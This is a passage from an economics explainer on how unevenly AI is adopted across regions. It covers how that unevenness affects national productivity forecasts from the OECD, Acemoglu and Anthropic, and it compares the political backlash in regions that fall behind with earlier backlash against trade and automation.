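Both datasets end before generative AI became widespread. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the AI in Huang's data was mostly software that recognised images and speech or made predictions. Neither study can show what happens to a region when its firms use AI to write letters, reports and code.

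### Why a local loss can come with a national gain

Huang's comparison also cannot show whether the high-adoption zones lost jobs or only gained fewer, because it leaves out anything that affects all zones equally, such as higher national income. The difference between zones is 1.25 points if the employment rate falls by 1 point in a low-adoption zone and by 2.25 in a high-adoption one. It is also 1.25 points if the rate rises by 2 points in the first zone and by 0.75 in the second.

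Huang estimated the national effect with a model of many regions that trade goods with each other. In the model, a firm can pay a one-off cost to adopt AI, which makes production cheaper. AI replaces some workers in the firm's region, but lower prices and higher incomes raise spending everywhere, including on work that AI can't do. She set the model's parameters to reproduce the local differences she had measured.

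The effect on national employment and wages depends on how much money AI saves. If it cuts costs by 27 per cent on the tasks it takes over, one more adopting firm per thousand raises the national employment rate by 0.14 percentage points and wages by about 1 per cent. With much smaller savings, the same adoption lowers employment by up to 0.20 percentage points and wages by up to 0.8 per cent. AI that is barely cheaper than a worker still replaces the worker, but customers have almost nothing extra to spend on other things.

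The direction of these effects is more useful than their size. In the model, one more adopting firm per thousand raises national output by 2.3 to 5.5 per cent. If that effect scaled linearly, a ten-percentage-point rise in adoption would more than triple output. Nearly a fifth of American firms now report using AI, under a broader definition, but output has not grown on anything like that scale.

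### Gaining from AI that other places use

A region that adopts no AI can still benefit from it. If AI makes an insurer in New York more productive and competition pushes its prices down, a family in rural Kansas pays less for insurance. Filippucci and colleagues use a trade model to trace such effects across 76 countries and 45 industries. In one of their examples, German drivers gain when Turkish carmakers become more productive, and also when Chinese steelmakers do, because Turkish cars contain Chinese steel.

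A place that does not adopt AI still has to compete with places that do. If plastics makers everywhere except Turkey use AI, Turkish firms lose customers and their workers have to move to other industries.

Filippucci and colleagues tested how far these effects cancel out by assuming, for each country in turn, that it adopted no AI while every other country did. Income per person in the median OECD country then grew only about 0.03 percentage points a year faster than it would with no AI anywhere, or roughly 0.3 per cent over ten years. When all countries adopted AI, the gains ranged from 0.1 to 0.95 percentage points a year.

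Suppose a hypothetical country has an income of $100, exports $30 of goods and services and imports $30. AI elsewhere makes its imports 5 per cent cheaper, which saves $1.50. Competition forces its exporters to cut their prices by 4 per cent, which costs $1.20. The country gains 30 cents overall.

Countries lose most by not adopting AI when they sell things that AI makes cheaper to produce elsewhere. Britain, which specialises in finance, and Israel, which specialises in computing services, would each lose about 0.2 points a year through weaker competitiveness, about a quarter of what they would gain if they adopted AI along with everyone else. Exporters of oil and minerals, such as Norway and Australia, would also lose heavily, because buyers can easily switch to another supplier.

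### What changes inside one country

The model by Filippucci and colleagues covers countries. Among other differences, regions of one country trade far more with each other, so both their savings on purchases and their losses on sales are larger. The table extends the invented example to two regions that adopt no AI and whose purchases and sales outside the region each equal 60 per cent of their income. The prices of farm goods fall by 1 per cent, since AI has little effect on farming, and the prices of office services fall by 8 per cent.

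| Per $100 of income | Saved on purchases | Lost on sales | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country in the example above | $1.50 | $1.20 | +$0.30 |
| Farm county | $3.00 | $0.60 | +$2.40 |
| Town that runs call centres and back offices | $3.00 | $4.80 | −$1.80 |

The town would lose even more if customers left altogether. By this logic, the regions most at risk sell office services to the rest of the country and adopt AI slowly, while a remote farm county might gain a little without using AI. A map that ranks places by exposure alone doesn't clearly show either kind of region.

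Workers can also move. The model assumes that they can change industries but not countries, and that everyone who wants work finds it. But a clerk in a small town may have no other industry to move into, and high rents discourage lower-paid workers from moving to the leading cities. Younger and better-paid people can leave more easily, so a region's losses may appear more as a shrinking and ageing population than as lower pay.

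AI may also spread more easily within a country than between countries. Filippucci and colleagues ran a version of the model in which firms learn about AI from their foreign suppliers. With learning as strong as past research on patents suggests, the extra gains are modest. With learning about six times as strong, Mexico's gains triple, largely because it buys so much from the United States. The stronger learning is an assumption, chosen so that Latin American adoption would rise as fast as in the slowest EU countries. Learning that strong is more plausible between regions of one country, since a national bank or supermarket chain can install the same system in every branch, though independent local firms would still have to learn about AI on their own.

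Finally, regions share a tax system. When earnings fall in one region, its residents pay less federal tax and receive more in benefits, and taxpayers elsewhere cover the difference. Taxes and transfers have offset much of the widening in income gaps between American states since the 1990s. Filippucci and colleagues left government budgets out of their model to keep it simple, so it omits these payments. The payments protect household incomes but don't bring back employers that have closed.

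## What national productivity forecasts assume about adoption

The productivity forecasts from the OECD, the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu and Anthropic all scale up AI's gains on individual tasks, and none uses a separate adoption rate for lagging regions. How much that matters depends on where each forecaster got the national adoption rate.

### The OECD's three numbers

Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2024), in *Miracle or Myth*, set out the OECD's method in a forecast for the United States. For each industry they calculated:

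gain over ten years = gain per task × share of tasks exposed to AI × share of firms using AI

In *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) extend an earlier forecast to six other rich countries, assuming a gain of 30 per cent per task. Experiments had found gains ranging from about 14 per cent in customer service to 56 per cent in coding, and 30 per cent is the average of the three most precise estimates. A cautious figure makes sense because researchers may run their experiments where they expect AI to work well.

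The OECD measured exposure using existing ratings of every task in O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. A task counts as exposed if AI would let a worker do it significantly faster. One set of ratings covers chatbots as they were in 2023, and another covers the same models with extra software built around them.

The adoption rate after ten years is 23 per cent in the low scenario and 40 per cent in the high one. The table multiplies these rates by the approximate exposure figures in the G7 paper.

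| | Low adoption, 2023 chatbots | High adoption, chatbots plus software |
|---|---|---|
| Share of firms using AI | 23% | 40% |
| Tasks exposed in finance, computing and professional services | 50% | 80% |
| Ten-year gain in those industries | 3.5% | 9.6% |
| Tasks exposed in farming, mining and construction | 10% | 30% |
| Ten-year gain in those industries | 0.7% | 3.6% |

Regions affect the OECD's national forecast indirectly, through the industries they specialise in. A farm county has few banks and software companies, and the forecast already allows for that by giving farming a small gain. It doesn't account for a bank in rural Kansas adopting AI later than a bank in New York. Part of the rural gap in AI use comes from industry mix, so reducing the forecast by the whole gap would count that part twice.

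### From one industry to the whole economy

The OECD then combines the industries in a model of the whole economy, which adds two effects.

Industries buy from each other, so productivity gains in one industry also lower costs in others. Suppose AI makes both a software company and a bank 4 per cent more productive, and purchases like software make up half of the bank's costs. The bank's costs fall by 4 per cent from its own use of AI and by about 2 per cent more because its purchases are cheaper.

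The second effect usually works in the opposite direction. When one industry becomes much more productive, spending and workers tend to move towards industries that have not, which then count for more in the average. Economists call this the Baumol effect, after William Baumol.

Imagine an economy with 50 workers in legal services and 50 in care, each producing one unit. Customers always want equal amounts of both. AI doubles what a legal worker can do. Legal services are half of the economy, so simply adding up the gains gives a rise of 50 per cent. But customers want more care as well, so about 17 legal workers have to become carers. Output is then about 67 units of each, a rise of a third. If workers can't change jobs, care stays at 50 units, nobody wants the additional legal services, and output does not rise.

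Filippucci, Gal and Schief's 2025 slides show that the OECD's low and high scenarios assume workers and capital move freely between industries. A third scenario keeps the high average adoption rate but assumes that workers and capital cannot move, that demand is inflexible, and that some industries adopt much more than others. These assumptions lower the estimated national gain. The model's barriers are between industries, but distance can also keep workers and capital from moving between them.

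The forecast for the United States was 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points of extra total factor productivity (TFP) growth a year over ten years, which corresponds to 0.4 to 0.9 points for labour productivity, or output per hour worked. The labour productivity range is higher because firms also invest in more equipment when it becomes more productive. Several forecasts seem to disagree only because they use different measures.

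### Adoption rates borrowed from electricity, computers and phones

The OECD based its assumptions about AI adoption in the 2030s on how older technologies spread. Slides from the OECD's *KI Forum* give the rise in use over ten years as 23 percentage points for electricity, 40 for computers and the internet, and 60 for mobile phones. The 2024 forecast used the rates for electricity and for computers and the internet, and the G7 forecast added the mobile phone rate as a fast scenario.

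These figures depend heavily on the starting date chosen for each technology. The OECD counts from a "user-friendly breakthrough", which means the electric motor for electricity, IBM's personal computer for computing and ChatGPT for AI. American power stations were selling electricity well before most factories had motors, so counting from the first station would make electricity's adoption look much slower. Nobody can yet know whether ChatGPT is AI's equivalent of the motor or of the power station.

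The electricity figure describes adoption by businesses, while the phone figure describes adoption by individuals. Buying a phone takes an afternoon and doesn't require reorganising a company, so the phone figure probably overstates how fast firms will adopt AI.

For the G7 paper, the OECD tried to count only firms that use AI regularly in their core business, excluding those that just occasionally draft an email with a chatbot. It had no suitable surveys for Britain and Japan, so it estimated their rates from digital infrastructure, skills and industry mix. It projected that by 2034 between 30 and about 60 per cent of firms would use AI this way in the United States, Canada, Britain and Germany, and between 15 and 50 per cent in France, Italy and Japan.

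If about 7 per cent of American firms used AI in 2024, the logistic formula gives a speed of 0.17 for reaching 30 per cent in ten years, close to the speed at which electricity spread through non-farm homes. Reaching 60 per cent takes a speed of 0.30. Microsoft's national figures for individual use imply about 0.47, so people are taking up AI tools faster than even the OECD's fast scenario expects firms to.

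The OECD bases its adoption paths on national data for electricity and computers, so they already include the regional lags in how those technologies spread. Its forecast needs lowering for slow regions only if AI spreads less evenly than they did.

### The later OECD figures

The G7 paper estimates that AI would add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in the United States and Britain, and 0.2 to 0.8 in Italy and Japan. Computers and the internet added about 1 to 1.5 points a year to American growth in the mid-1990s, so even the highest estimate is no larger than that boom. Most of the difference between countries comes from adoption and industry mix. The five industries most exposed to AI produce about a quarter of American output and around 15 per cent of output in Japan, Italy and Germany.

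The OECD repeated these estimates in a 2026 report on growth, which Conversable Economist quotes. With slow adoption, the estimated gains are 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points across the G7, where labour productivity grew by only 0.6 per cent a year from 2014 to 2023.

On 4 December 2026 the OECD published its newest forecast, 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points of productivity growth a year from AI, according to Xinhua's *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026). The forecast starts from current adoption and depends on people using AI more widely and more intensively. The OECD also said that AI could do more than it projects. The range may cover a broader group of countries than the American forecasts, so it isn't necessarily a downgrade.

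### Acemoglu, Anthropic and Oxford Economics

Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) made the best-known low forecast. He took about 20 per cent of American work tasks to be exposed to AI. From a study of computer vision, he estimated that firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23 per cent of these within ten years, or 4.6 per cent of all tasks. AI would cut the cost of those tasks by about 14 per cent. Multiplying 4.6 per cent by 14 per cent gives a gain in total factor productivity of roughly 0.7 per cent over the decade, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year.

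Acemoglu's forecast and the OECD's low scenario both use an adoption figure of 23 per cent. The figure is a share of exposed tasks in Acemoglu's forecast and a share of firms in the OECD's, and the two come from unrelated sources. Both forecasts multiply by it at the same step, yet the OECD's gain is nearly four times as large. The difference comes almost entirely from their assumptions about how many tasks AI can help with, how much it helps, and how gains spread between industries.

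Anthropic's January 2026 estimate was much higher, at 1.8 percentage points of extra labour productivity growth a year for a decade. The company used Claude to estimate how long each task in a sample of a million conversations would have taken a person with and without AI, then combined the time savings, weighting each task by its share of the national wage bill.

Claude often fails at a task, and multiplying each time saving by the task's success rate lowers this estimate to 1.2 points for the chat service and 1.0 for the programming interface. If the tasks in a job also depend on each other, the slow ones limit the gain from speeding up the others. A teacher who prepares lessons faster, for example, still has to stand in front of the class. If that dependence is fairly strong, the estimates fall to 0.6 to 0.8 points.

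The 1.8 figure also depends on counting only tasks that appeared in at least 200 of the million conversations. Anthropic chose that threshold because it reproduced an earlier estimate, so the agreement between the two estimates is weak evidence for either. Including every task with at least 15 conversations gives about 5 points a year.

Anthropic's estimate assumes more adoption than any of the others. It spreads the whole gain over ten years, which in effect assumes that by the end of the decade everyone who does these tasks will use AI as effectively as current Claude users do. Anthropic's own regional data show that this is far from true, but it didn't use them in the estimate. If adoption reached only 40 per cent, the OECD's high figure in 2024, Anthropic's 1.0 to 1.2 points would shrink to 0.4 to 0.5, at the bottom of the OECD's range. Different adoption assumptions therefore explain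 most of the gap between the two estimates.

The consultancy Oxford Economics varies the speed of adoption directly. In its scenario with faster adoption, the world economy grows by close to 3 per cent a year in the 2030s, compared with 2.4 per cent in its baseline. The boost is largest while AI is spreading and fades as adoption nears its limit. These figures are for the whole world, so they don't show when any one region would gain.

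| Forecast | Extra growth a year (points) | Place and measure | Adoption assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | under 0.1 | US, TFP | 23% of exposed tasks within ten years |
| OECD, 2024 | 0.25–0.6 | US, TFP | 23% or 40% of firms after ten years |
| OECD, 2025 | 0.4–1.3 | US and Britain, labour productivity | 30% to about 60% of firms by 2034 |
| Anthropic, January 2026 | 1.0–1.8 | US, labour productivity | In effect, everyone within ten years |
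| Oxford Economics, faster adoption | about 0.6 | World GDP | Faster than its baseline |

### What AI could do in 2023 and what it can do now

The 2024 forecasts are out of date. Their exposure ratings are based on the language models of 2023, and their estimates of time saved come from experiments with tools of about the same age.

The Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) describes how quickly AI has improved since then. It cites an estimate that better algorithms make models three times as efficient each year, so after three years the same result needs about a twenty-seventh of the computing. Acemoglu's 23 per cent was a judgement about which tasks would be worth the cost of automating, so a fall in computing needs that large is directly relevant to it.

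Models also complete longer and longer software tasks, and AI has helped resolve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics. Even Anthropic's estimate is somewhat dated, because it uses conversations from November 2025, just before the company released Claude Opus 4.5. That model succeeded half of the time on software tasks that take a person about five hours, compared with about two hours for its predecessor, Sonnet 4.5.

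Better AI raises the gain per task and the share of tasks exposed, but not necessarily the share of firms using it. Carollo and colleagues find that most American firms still use AI lightly or not at all. The forecasters who made low estimates in 2024 were probably too pessimistic about what AI could do, but they may still be right about how quickly firms adopt it.

Forecasts also depend on which kind of AI use the forecaster counts. In an economy where 40 per cent of tasks are exposed and AI improves each by 30 per cent, full use would raise productivity by 12 per cent. About 18 per cent of American firms report using AI, which gives a gain of 2.2 per cent. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* cites a tracker that found 41 per cent of workers had used generative AI at work, which gives 4.9 per cent. The OECD reports that fewer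 than 10 per cent of people use it at work every day, which gives at most 1.2 per cent. The highest estimate is about four times the lowest, and no plausible correction for regional differences is that large.

### How much rural counties lower the national figure today

Microsoft's county estimates put AI use at 31.3 per cent nationally and 32.9 per cent in metropolitan counties. If every county used AI at the metropolitan rate, national use would rise by 1.6 percentage points, or about a twentieth. A forecast of 0.6 points of extra growth a year would rise to about 0.63.

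The effect is small because few people live in the counties that lag. Rural areas also produce somewhat less per person, so weighting by output would make the effect even smaller.

However, the size of the correction depends on which places are used for comparison. Many American metropolitan areas lag well behind San Francisco or Washington. If everywhere matched Maryland, which leads Microsoft's ranking of states at 36.3 per cent, national use would be 16 per cent higher. A forecaster who surveyed only the leading cities would overestimate national use by even more.

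### How a five-year lag changes a ten-year forecast

Today's gap can't show what will happen as adoption continues. Suppose the leading part of a country follows an S-curve with a ceiling of 60 per cent, a speed of 0.5 and a midpoint in year 6. By year 10 its adoption is:

60 / (1 + e^(−0.5 × (10 − 6))) = 53 per cent

The lagging part follows the same curve five years later, so its midpoint is in year 11 and its adoption in year 10 is 23 per cent. The 30-point gap matters to the country in proportion to the lagging area's share of output:

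- If it produces 14 per cent of output, about the share of Americans who live outside metropolitan areas, national adoption is 48.6 per cent, which is 8 per cent below the figure with no lag.
- If it produces half of output, national adoption is 38 per cent, which is 29 per cent below.

These lags would reduce a forecast of 0.6 points a year to about 0.55 and 0.43 points, respectively. Even the larger reduction is smaller than the difference between the OECD's high and low scenarios in 2024.

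A five-year lag is long compared with current estimates. Rural counties appear to be about two years behind metropolitan ones in AI use, if both will eventually reach the same level of adoption. In this example, a two-year lag in 14 per cent of the economy lowers national adoption in year 10 by only 2.4 per cent.

The next table compares the late start with two other ways the area could lag. In one, it reaches a tenth of its ceiling in the same year as the leaders but adopts at half their speed. In the other, it keeps pace with the leaders but has a ceiling half as high.

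| What the lagging area does | Its adoption in year 10 | National shortfall in year 10, if it has 14% / 50% of output | Its adoption in year 20 | National shortfall in year 20, if it has 14% / 50% of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts five years late | 23% | 8% / 29% | 59% | 0.1% / 0.5% |
| Spreads at half the speed | 29% | 6% / 23% | 55% | 1% / 4% |
| Has half the ceiling | 26% | 7% / 25% | 30% | 7% / 25% |

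A ten-year forecast would need almost the same correction in all three cases, but by year 20 only the low ceiling still makes a large difference.

Between years 10 and 15, adoption rises by 6 points in the leading area and by 30 in the late-starting one. A country with large late-starting regions would therefore see less growth from AI than forecast in the first decade and more in the second.

These figures measure use. The loss is bigger if the lagging area also gains less from each use, as most counties did from the business internet in the 1990s. If the area produces half of output, starts five years late and gets half the benefit per user, in year 10 it would add 11 points of benefit against the leaders' 53, and the national gain would be 39 per cent smaller than with no lag.

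### Does AI escape the old delays?

The argument for a short lag is that almost everything AI needs is already in place. A farm in 1935 needed a power line, wiring and a motor before electricity was useful. An accountant in a small town already has a computer and usually an internet connection, and can use the same model on the same day as an accountant in Manhattan. Improvements arrive over the same connection, whereas upgrading older technologies meant sending someone to replace the equipment. According to the OECD's slides, the cost of AI is also falling rapidly, as computing costs did.

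Some software also has new ways of working built in, so a small firm that buys a bookkeeping program with AI inside might gain from it without redesigning anything. In November 2025, users handed over tasks almost entirely in three quarters of Claude's use through its programming interface, compared with less than half in the chat service. Office and administrative work, such as processing documents and managing schedules, made up 13 per cent of the interface's use, up 3 percentage points from August.

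The opposing argument is that reorganising work takes longer than gaining access to a new technology. In testimony to the US Senate, Rinehart (2026) cites the delay in redesigning factories for electric motors, and dates the payoff to after 1914–17, when looser regulation let manufacturers experiment. The OECD's December outlook similarly found that most firms that use AI have not yet reorganised their work around it.

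Surveys suggest that the ability to reorganise is unevenly spread. Alexander Bick, David Deming and colleagues found that workers use AI more in companies and countries with better personnel management, according to Conversable Economist. *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* (Colajanni, 2026), a study for the European chambers of commerce, finds that small and medium-sized firms trail large ones in AI adoption in every country considered. It also links adoption to higher labour productivity, most clearly for image recognition and automated processes. But well-run firms may be both more productive and more likely to adopt AI, so the link doesn't show how much a poorly run firm would gain by buying the same tools.

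Optimists and those who expect a long lag are partly talking about different stages. The optimists are clearly right about access wherever people can get good broadband. Individuals also seem to be adopting AI much faster than they adopted electricity. The argument for a long lag rests on productive use, for which nobody has good regional data. If that argument is right, differences in AI use between counties will narrow over the next few years while differences in output per worker persist.

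AI itself could shorten the delay by advising firms on how to reorganise or by doing the reorganised work. Electric motors, by contrast, could not redesign the factories that used them. But a manager still has to decide to use AI this way and trust the results, and badly managed firms may be slow to do either.

### What the productivity figures show so far

According to Syverson (2026), American labour productivity has been growing faster than in the 2010s, when it rose by about 1.5 per cent a year, roughly half the rate of 1995–2004. Economists disagree about whether AI is responsible for the faster growth.

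Jason Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, separates AI's effect on spending from its effect on productivity. Using the Federal Reserve's model of the economy, he estimates that the data-centre boom has raised American GDP by only about 0.3 per cent. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres was 1.3 per cent of GDP above its earlier trend, but about three quarters of that went on imported equipment, which does not add to American output. Rising share prices have also encouraged people to spend more, and the two effects together have raised GDP by about 0.6 per cent.

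Furman, an economist who advised President Obama, thinks AI has also begun to raise productivity slightly, but he calls the signs "debatable and not large". His figures of 0.3 and 0.6 per cent exclude any such gain, so they are not evidence for or against the OECD's forecasts. Building data centres would raise GDP even if nobody outside the technology industry used them well.

Carollo and colleagues similarly conclude that AI's effect on national productivity has been small, and that the recent pickup mostly began before generative AI spread. Fortune (2026) reports that Federal Reserve researchers see labour productivity rising while total factor productivity (TFP) barely grows. Output per hour can rise because each worker has more equipment, an effect that TFP growth excludes. The same gap opened in the mid-1990s, before the internet's full benefits arrived, so weak TFP growth now doesn't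 rule out strong TFP growth later.

Other explanations fit the data too. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* argues that labour productivity growth of about 2.5 per cent no longer looks like a technology boom once adjusted for how intensively firms use their existing staff and machines. The Economist notes that tighter immigration has removed workers from farming and construction, where output per worker is relatively low, which raises the average even if nobody becomes more productive.

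geekway, in *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, is more hopeful, though the author admits that "probably here" would have been more accurate. The post describes a bet between two economists, Erik Brynjolfsson and Robert Gordon. Brynjolfsson wins if productivity in American private business outside farming grows by more than 1.8 per cent a year on average from 2020 to 2029. The result will settle the bet but not the argument about AI, because immigration, investment and the pandemic all affect the same average.

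Productivity figures could not yet show which forecast is right, even if economists agreed on how to read them. If AI's gains follow the S-curve in the example above, with ChatGPT's release in late 2022 as year 0, about 30 per cent of the ten-year gain would have arrived by the end of 2026. The OECD's 2024 range for labour productivity would then imply that AI has added 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points a year to growth so far, or less if firms need time to reorganise. Labour productivity growth across the OECD countries doubled from 0.6 to 1.2 per cent between 2023 and 2024, according to the OECD's *Productivity growth in a challenging global environment*, so ordinary year-to-year swings are about as large as the effect economists are looking for.

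## Political reaction in regions that fall behind

People in a region that falls behind may demand the missing technology, as American farmers did before electrification became a federal programme. They may also turn against the technology, or against the politicians they blame for their region's decline.

Three grievances can lead to a political reaction. They arise in different places, and only the first comes from using too little AI. A farm county may miss gains that cities enjoy. A town that processes insurance claims may lose jobs to AI. Residents of a county with a large data centre that runs AI may pay higher electricity bills for a service that people elsewhere use.

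### Economic decline and votes against the European Union

In 2018 the economic geographer Andrés Rodríguez-Pose called the rise in anti-establishment voting "the revenge of the places that don't matter". He argued that the anger behind it came from once-prosperous areas that had declined for decades and whose residents had repeatedly heard that the future lay elsewhere. In his view, even residents with good jobs or pensions may vote against the establishment because their whole area has declined.

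Dijkstra, Poelman and Rodríguez-Pose (2018), in *The Geography of EU Discontent*, tested the idea in more than 63,000 electoral districts across the 28 countries then in the European Union (EU). They used political scientists' ratings to identify parties opposed to European integration. These parties' share of the vote across the EU rose from 10 per cent in 2000 to 18 per cent in 2018.

They then compared districts within the same country, adjusting for differences in income, employment, education, age, migration, population density and distance from the capital. The table shows their results for national elections between 2013 and 2018.

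| Difference between districts in one country | Change in vote share of parties opposed to EU integration |
|---|---|
| GDP per head grew 1 point a year more slowly, 2000–2014 | +2.1 points |
| Industry's share of jobs fell by 1 point more | +0.3 points |
| Share of adults with higher education is 10 points lower | +1.7 points |
| Employment rate is 10 points lower | +1.4 points |
| GDP per head is higher by a tenth of the EU average | +1.1 points |
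| Number of jobs grew 1 point a year more slowly | −0.5 points |
| Population grew 1 point a year more slowly | −0.7 points |

A region that grows one percentage point a year more slowly for 14 years ends up about 13 per cent poorer than it would otherwise have been. A two-point shift in the vote is a modest reaction to a loss that large. Among regions with the same growth, the richer ones voted more heavily against the EU, which suggests that voters respond more to falling behind than to poverty.

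Surprisingly, shrinking populations and slower job growth were associated with fewer anti-EU votes. Dijkstra and colleagues suggest that governments may have protected jobs in declining regions by expanding public employment. Some of the unhappiest residents may also have moved away and voted elsewhere.

The 2.1-point estimate depends heavily on which parties count as anti-EU. It falls to 0.7 points when only strongly opposed parties count, and to 0.6 points when parties that are only somewhat opposed, such as Italy's Five Star Movement and Hungary's Fidesz, are added to the original group. The drop from 2.1 to 0.6 implies that these milder parties did about 1.6 points worse in slow-growing places. Much of the link between decline and voting therefore reflects support for harder-line parties in place of milder ones, with a smaller increase in Eurosceptic votes overall.

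National politics also matters far more than local conditions. Regional growth and the share of votes for unrated parties explain about 13 per cent of the variation in the anti-EU vote between districts. Adding the country each district is in raises this to 61 per cent, and all the other local characteristics add one more percentage point. Spaniards were among the Europeans who trusted the EU least, yet Spain had no significant anti-EU party.

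Slow growth might not be the cause of the votes. To test this, Dijkstra and colleagues predicted each region's growth from its birth rate, assuming that birth rates affect voting only through the economy. The link between slow growth and the votes was stronger when they used predicted growth. But places with high birth rates may also differ in religion or social attitudes, which could affect votes directly, so the test is weak.

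*The geography of EU discontent and the regional development trap* finds that the longer a region had been in a development trap, the more it voted for Eurosceptic parties between 2013 and 2022. Regions in such a trap have lost ground in growth, employment and productivity, compared with their neighbours and with their own past. Many of them have middle or high incomes. According to European Commission slides on this research, the effect is seven times as large when researchers use data for 2001–2018 as when they use data for 2018 alone. One year's figures are noisy, which probably explains part of that difference.

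### Whether the place or its people matter more

Arzheimer and Bernemann (2024), in *The geography of radical right-wing populism*, find that local conditions in Germany had little effect on attitudes associated with the radical right, such as hostility to immigrants and support for authoritarian rule. They used a survey from just before the 2017 election that recorded where each person lived. Local deprivation, population decline, migration and rurality had weak effects or none.

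The makeup of an area's population and place resentment, the feeling that the rest of society neglects one's area, were much better predictors. Living in the former East Germany also made a substantial difference, while feeling attached to one's locality mattered less than expected.

Place resentment may predict these attitudes partly because the two are similar. Someone who believes that a distant elite ignores ordinary people will probably also say that it ignores their town.

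The makeup of the population is a more serious challenge to Rodríguez-Pose's argument, although decline can change who lives in a place. Suppose 30 of a town's 100 voters are graduates, and a radical party wins 10 per cent of the graduates and 30 per cent of the others, which gives it 24 per cent of the vote. If the town's main employer closes and half the graduates leave, the party's share rises to 26.5 per cent, although nobody has changed their mind. A study that compares only towns with the same share of graduates would miss this effect.

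The 2.5-point rise in this example is about as large as the estimated effect of slower growth in the EU. It would not change the national result, because the graduates would vote in their new homes, but it could change who represents the town.

European results may not apply fully to the United States. Rodríguez-Pose, Terrero-Dávila and Lee compared American counties with small European regions and found that the factors linked to far-right voting differ in some respects between the two.

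### Import competition and American elections

Studies of lost work have stronger evidence of cause and effect because researchers can often trace the source of the loss. The best-known American example is competition from Chinese imports, which closed many factories in the 2000s. China's share of world manufacturing exports rose from 4.8 per cent in 2000 to 15.1 per cent in 2010.

Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020), in *Importing Political Polarization?*, estimated how exposed each American commuting zone was to competition from Chinese imports. They combined each zone's initial mix of industries with the growth of Chinese imports in each industry, much as Huang later estimated local AI adoption. They used only the import growth that came from China's rising ability to export, because growth driven by American demand could also reflect local booms.

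Between 2004 and 2016, viewers in exposed areas moved towards Fox News, the conservative television channel. Republican presidential candidates gained votes there between 2000 and 2016. Exposed districts were also more likely to elect a Republican to Congress in every election from 2010 to 2016, and the gains went to conservatives more than to moderates.

Import competition increased Republicans' share of congressional seats much more than their share of the vote. Its effect on their overall vote share was small, and in some years negative. Republicans gained votes in close districts, while Democrats gained them in safe districts, where extra votes won no additional seats.

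The direction of the reaction also depended on the area's racial makeup. Exposed areas with a white majority became more likely to elect conservative Republicans, and those with a non-white majority became more likely to elect liberal Democrats. Moderate Democrats lost ground in both. Autor and colleagues caution that dividing the data this way raises the risk of chance findings, and they call their evidence strong but not definitive.

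There are two possible explanations for why hardship pushes voters to extremes, and both could apply at once. One is that lost jobs increase the need for public aid while reducing local tax revenue, so groups compete for less money. The other is that hardship may make people identify more strongly with their ethnic or national group, which politicians can exploit.

Other research that Autor and colleagues cite found that import competition made members of Congress from both parties more likely to support trade restrictions. A region's grievance can therefore change policy even if the region keeps electing the same party.

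### How much economic shocks explain

Autor and his co-authors estimated earlier that halving the growth of Chinese imports would have reduced the Republican margin in the 2016 presidential election by 1.7 points in Pennsylvania, 2.2 in Wisconsin and 1.8 in Michigan. The Democrat would then have won all three states and defeated Donald Trump.

Margalit, in *Economic causes of populism*, uses these figures to argue that an economic shock can decide an election while explaining very little of the vote. About two points were enough to change the winner, but nearly half of voters in those states chose Trump, most of them for other reasons. He makes the same argument about Britain's EU referendum, which Leave won with 52 per cent.

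Margalit gives more weight to social change. More people go to university, cities have grown, and populations have become more diverse. He thinks many older, white and less educated voters resent losing status as a result. He also cites studies in which people's worries about immigration have little to do with their own finances. He admits that cultural causes are harder to measure, but argues that this does not make them less important.

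*The Populist Backlash Against Globalization* (Scheiring, Serrano-Alarcón and colleagues, 2024) reviews 36 studies designed to identify cause and effect. All of them found that economic insecurity increased support for populists, commonly explaining about a third of recent rises in that support.

That estimate is probably too high. Scheiring and colleagues found clear signs that studies with weak results were less likely to be published, although the link remained after they adjusted for this. Most of the research covers Western Europe and North America.

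The two positions are compatible because one concerns the rise in a populist party's support and the other concerns its total vote. If support rises from 10 to 19 per cent and economic insecurity causes a third of the rise, insecurity accounts for 3 points, or about a sixth of the total vote. The share of the rise is more useful for judging how much a new shock, such as AI, might add. Margalit's point about the total vote matters more for judging whether helping the people who lose work would end a populist movement, which it probably would not.

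### Robots, threshing machines and strikes

Industrial robots are a closer parallel to AI than imports are. *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021) covers voters in 13 European countries between 1999 and 2015.

Anelli and colleagues measured each person's exposure to robots by estimating which occupations that person would probably have had before automation. They combined these estimates with how easily machines could do that work and how fast the country was adopting robots. They didn't rely on people's current jobs because someone who has already lost a factory job would no longer appear to be at risk.

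People who were more exposed to robots were more likely to support the radical right, even after adjusting for hostility to immigrants, traditional values, fear of losing status and exposure to globalisation. In an earlier working paper, Anelli and the same co-authors also linked exposure to lower satisfaction with democracy and less confidence in one's own political influence. However, the exposure estimate partly reflects personal characteristics. People with little education and few qualifications would score highly on it, and they may support the radical right for reasons unrelated to robots.

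In 1830, English farm labourers reacted to new threshing machines by destroying them. Threshing, which separates grain from the stalks, had given them work in winter, when there was little else to do. The unrest is known as the Captain Swing riots, after the invented name on the rioters' threatening letters. According to a summary by the American Economic Association, there were more than 3,000 incidents across 45 counties, including arson, looting and attacks on officials.

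In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) used newspaper advertisements to locate threshing machines and found more riots in the places that had them. Farmers might have bought machines because their labourers were already rebellious, so Caprettini and Voth also predicted machine use from the share of heavy soil in each parish, which unrest could not affect, and still found the link. Soil may also have affected how much other work a parish offered and how poor its labourers were, so this method does not rule out every other explanation.

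The machines caused fewer riots where labourers could find other jobs, and more where enclosure had made them poorer. Enclosure turned common land, on which villagers had kept animals and gathered fuel, into private farms. Bad weather, a poor harvest and news of revolutions in France and Belgium also contributed to the unrest.

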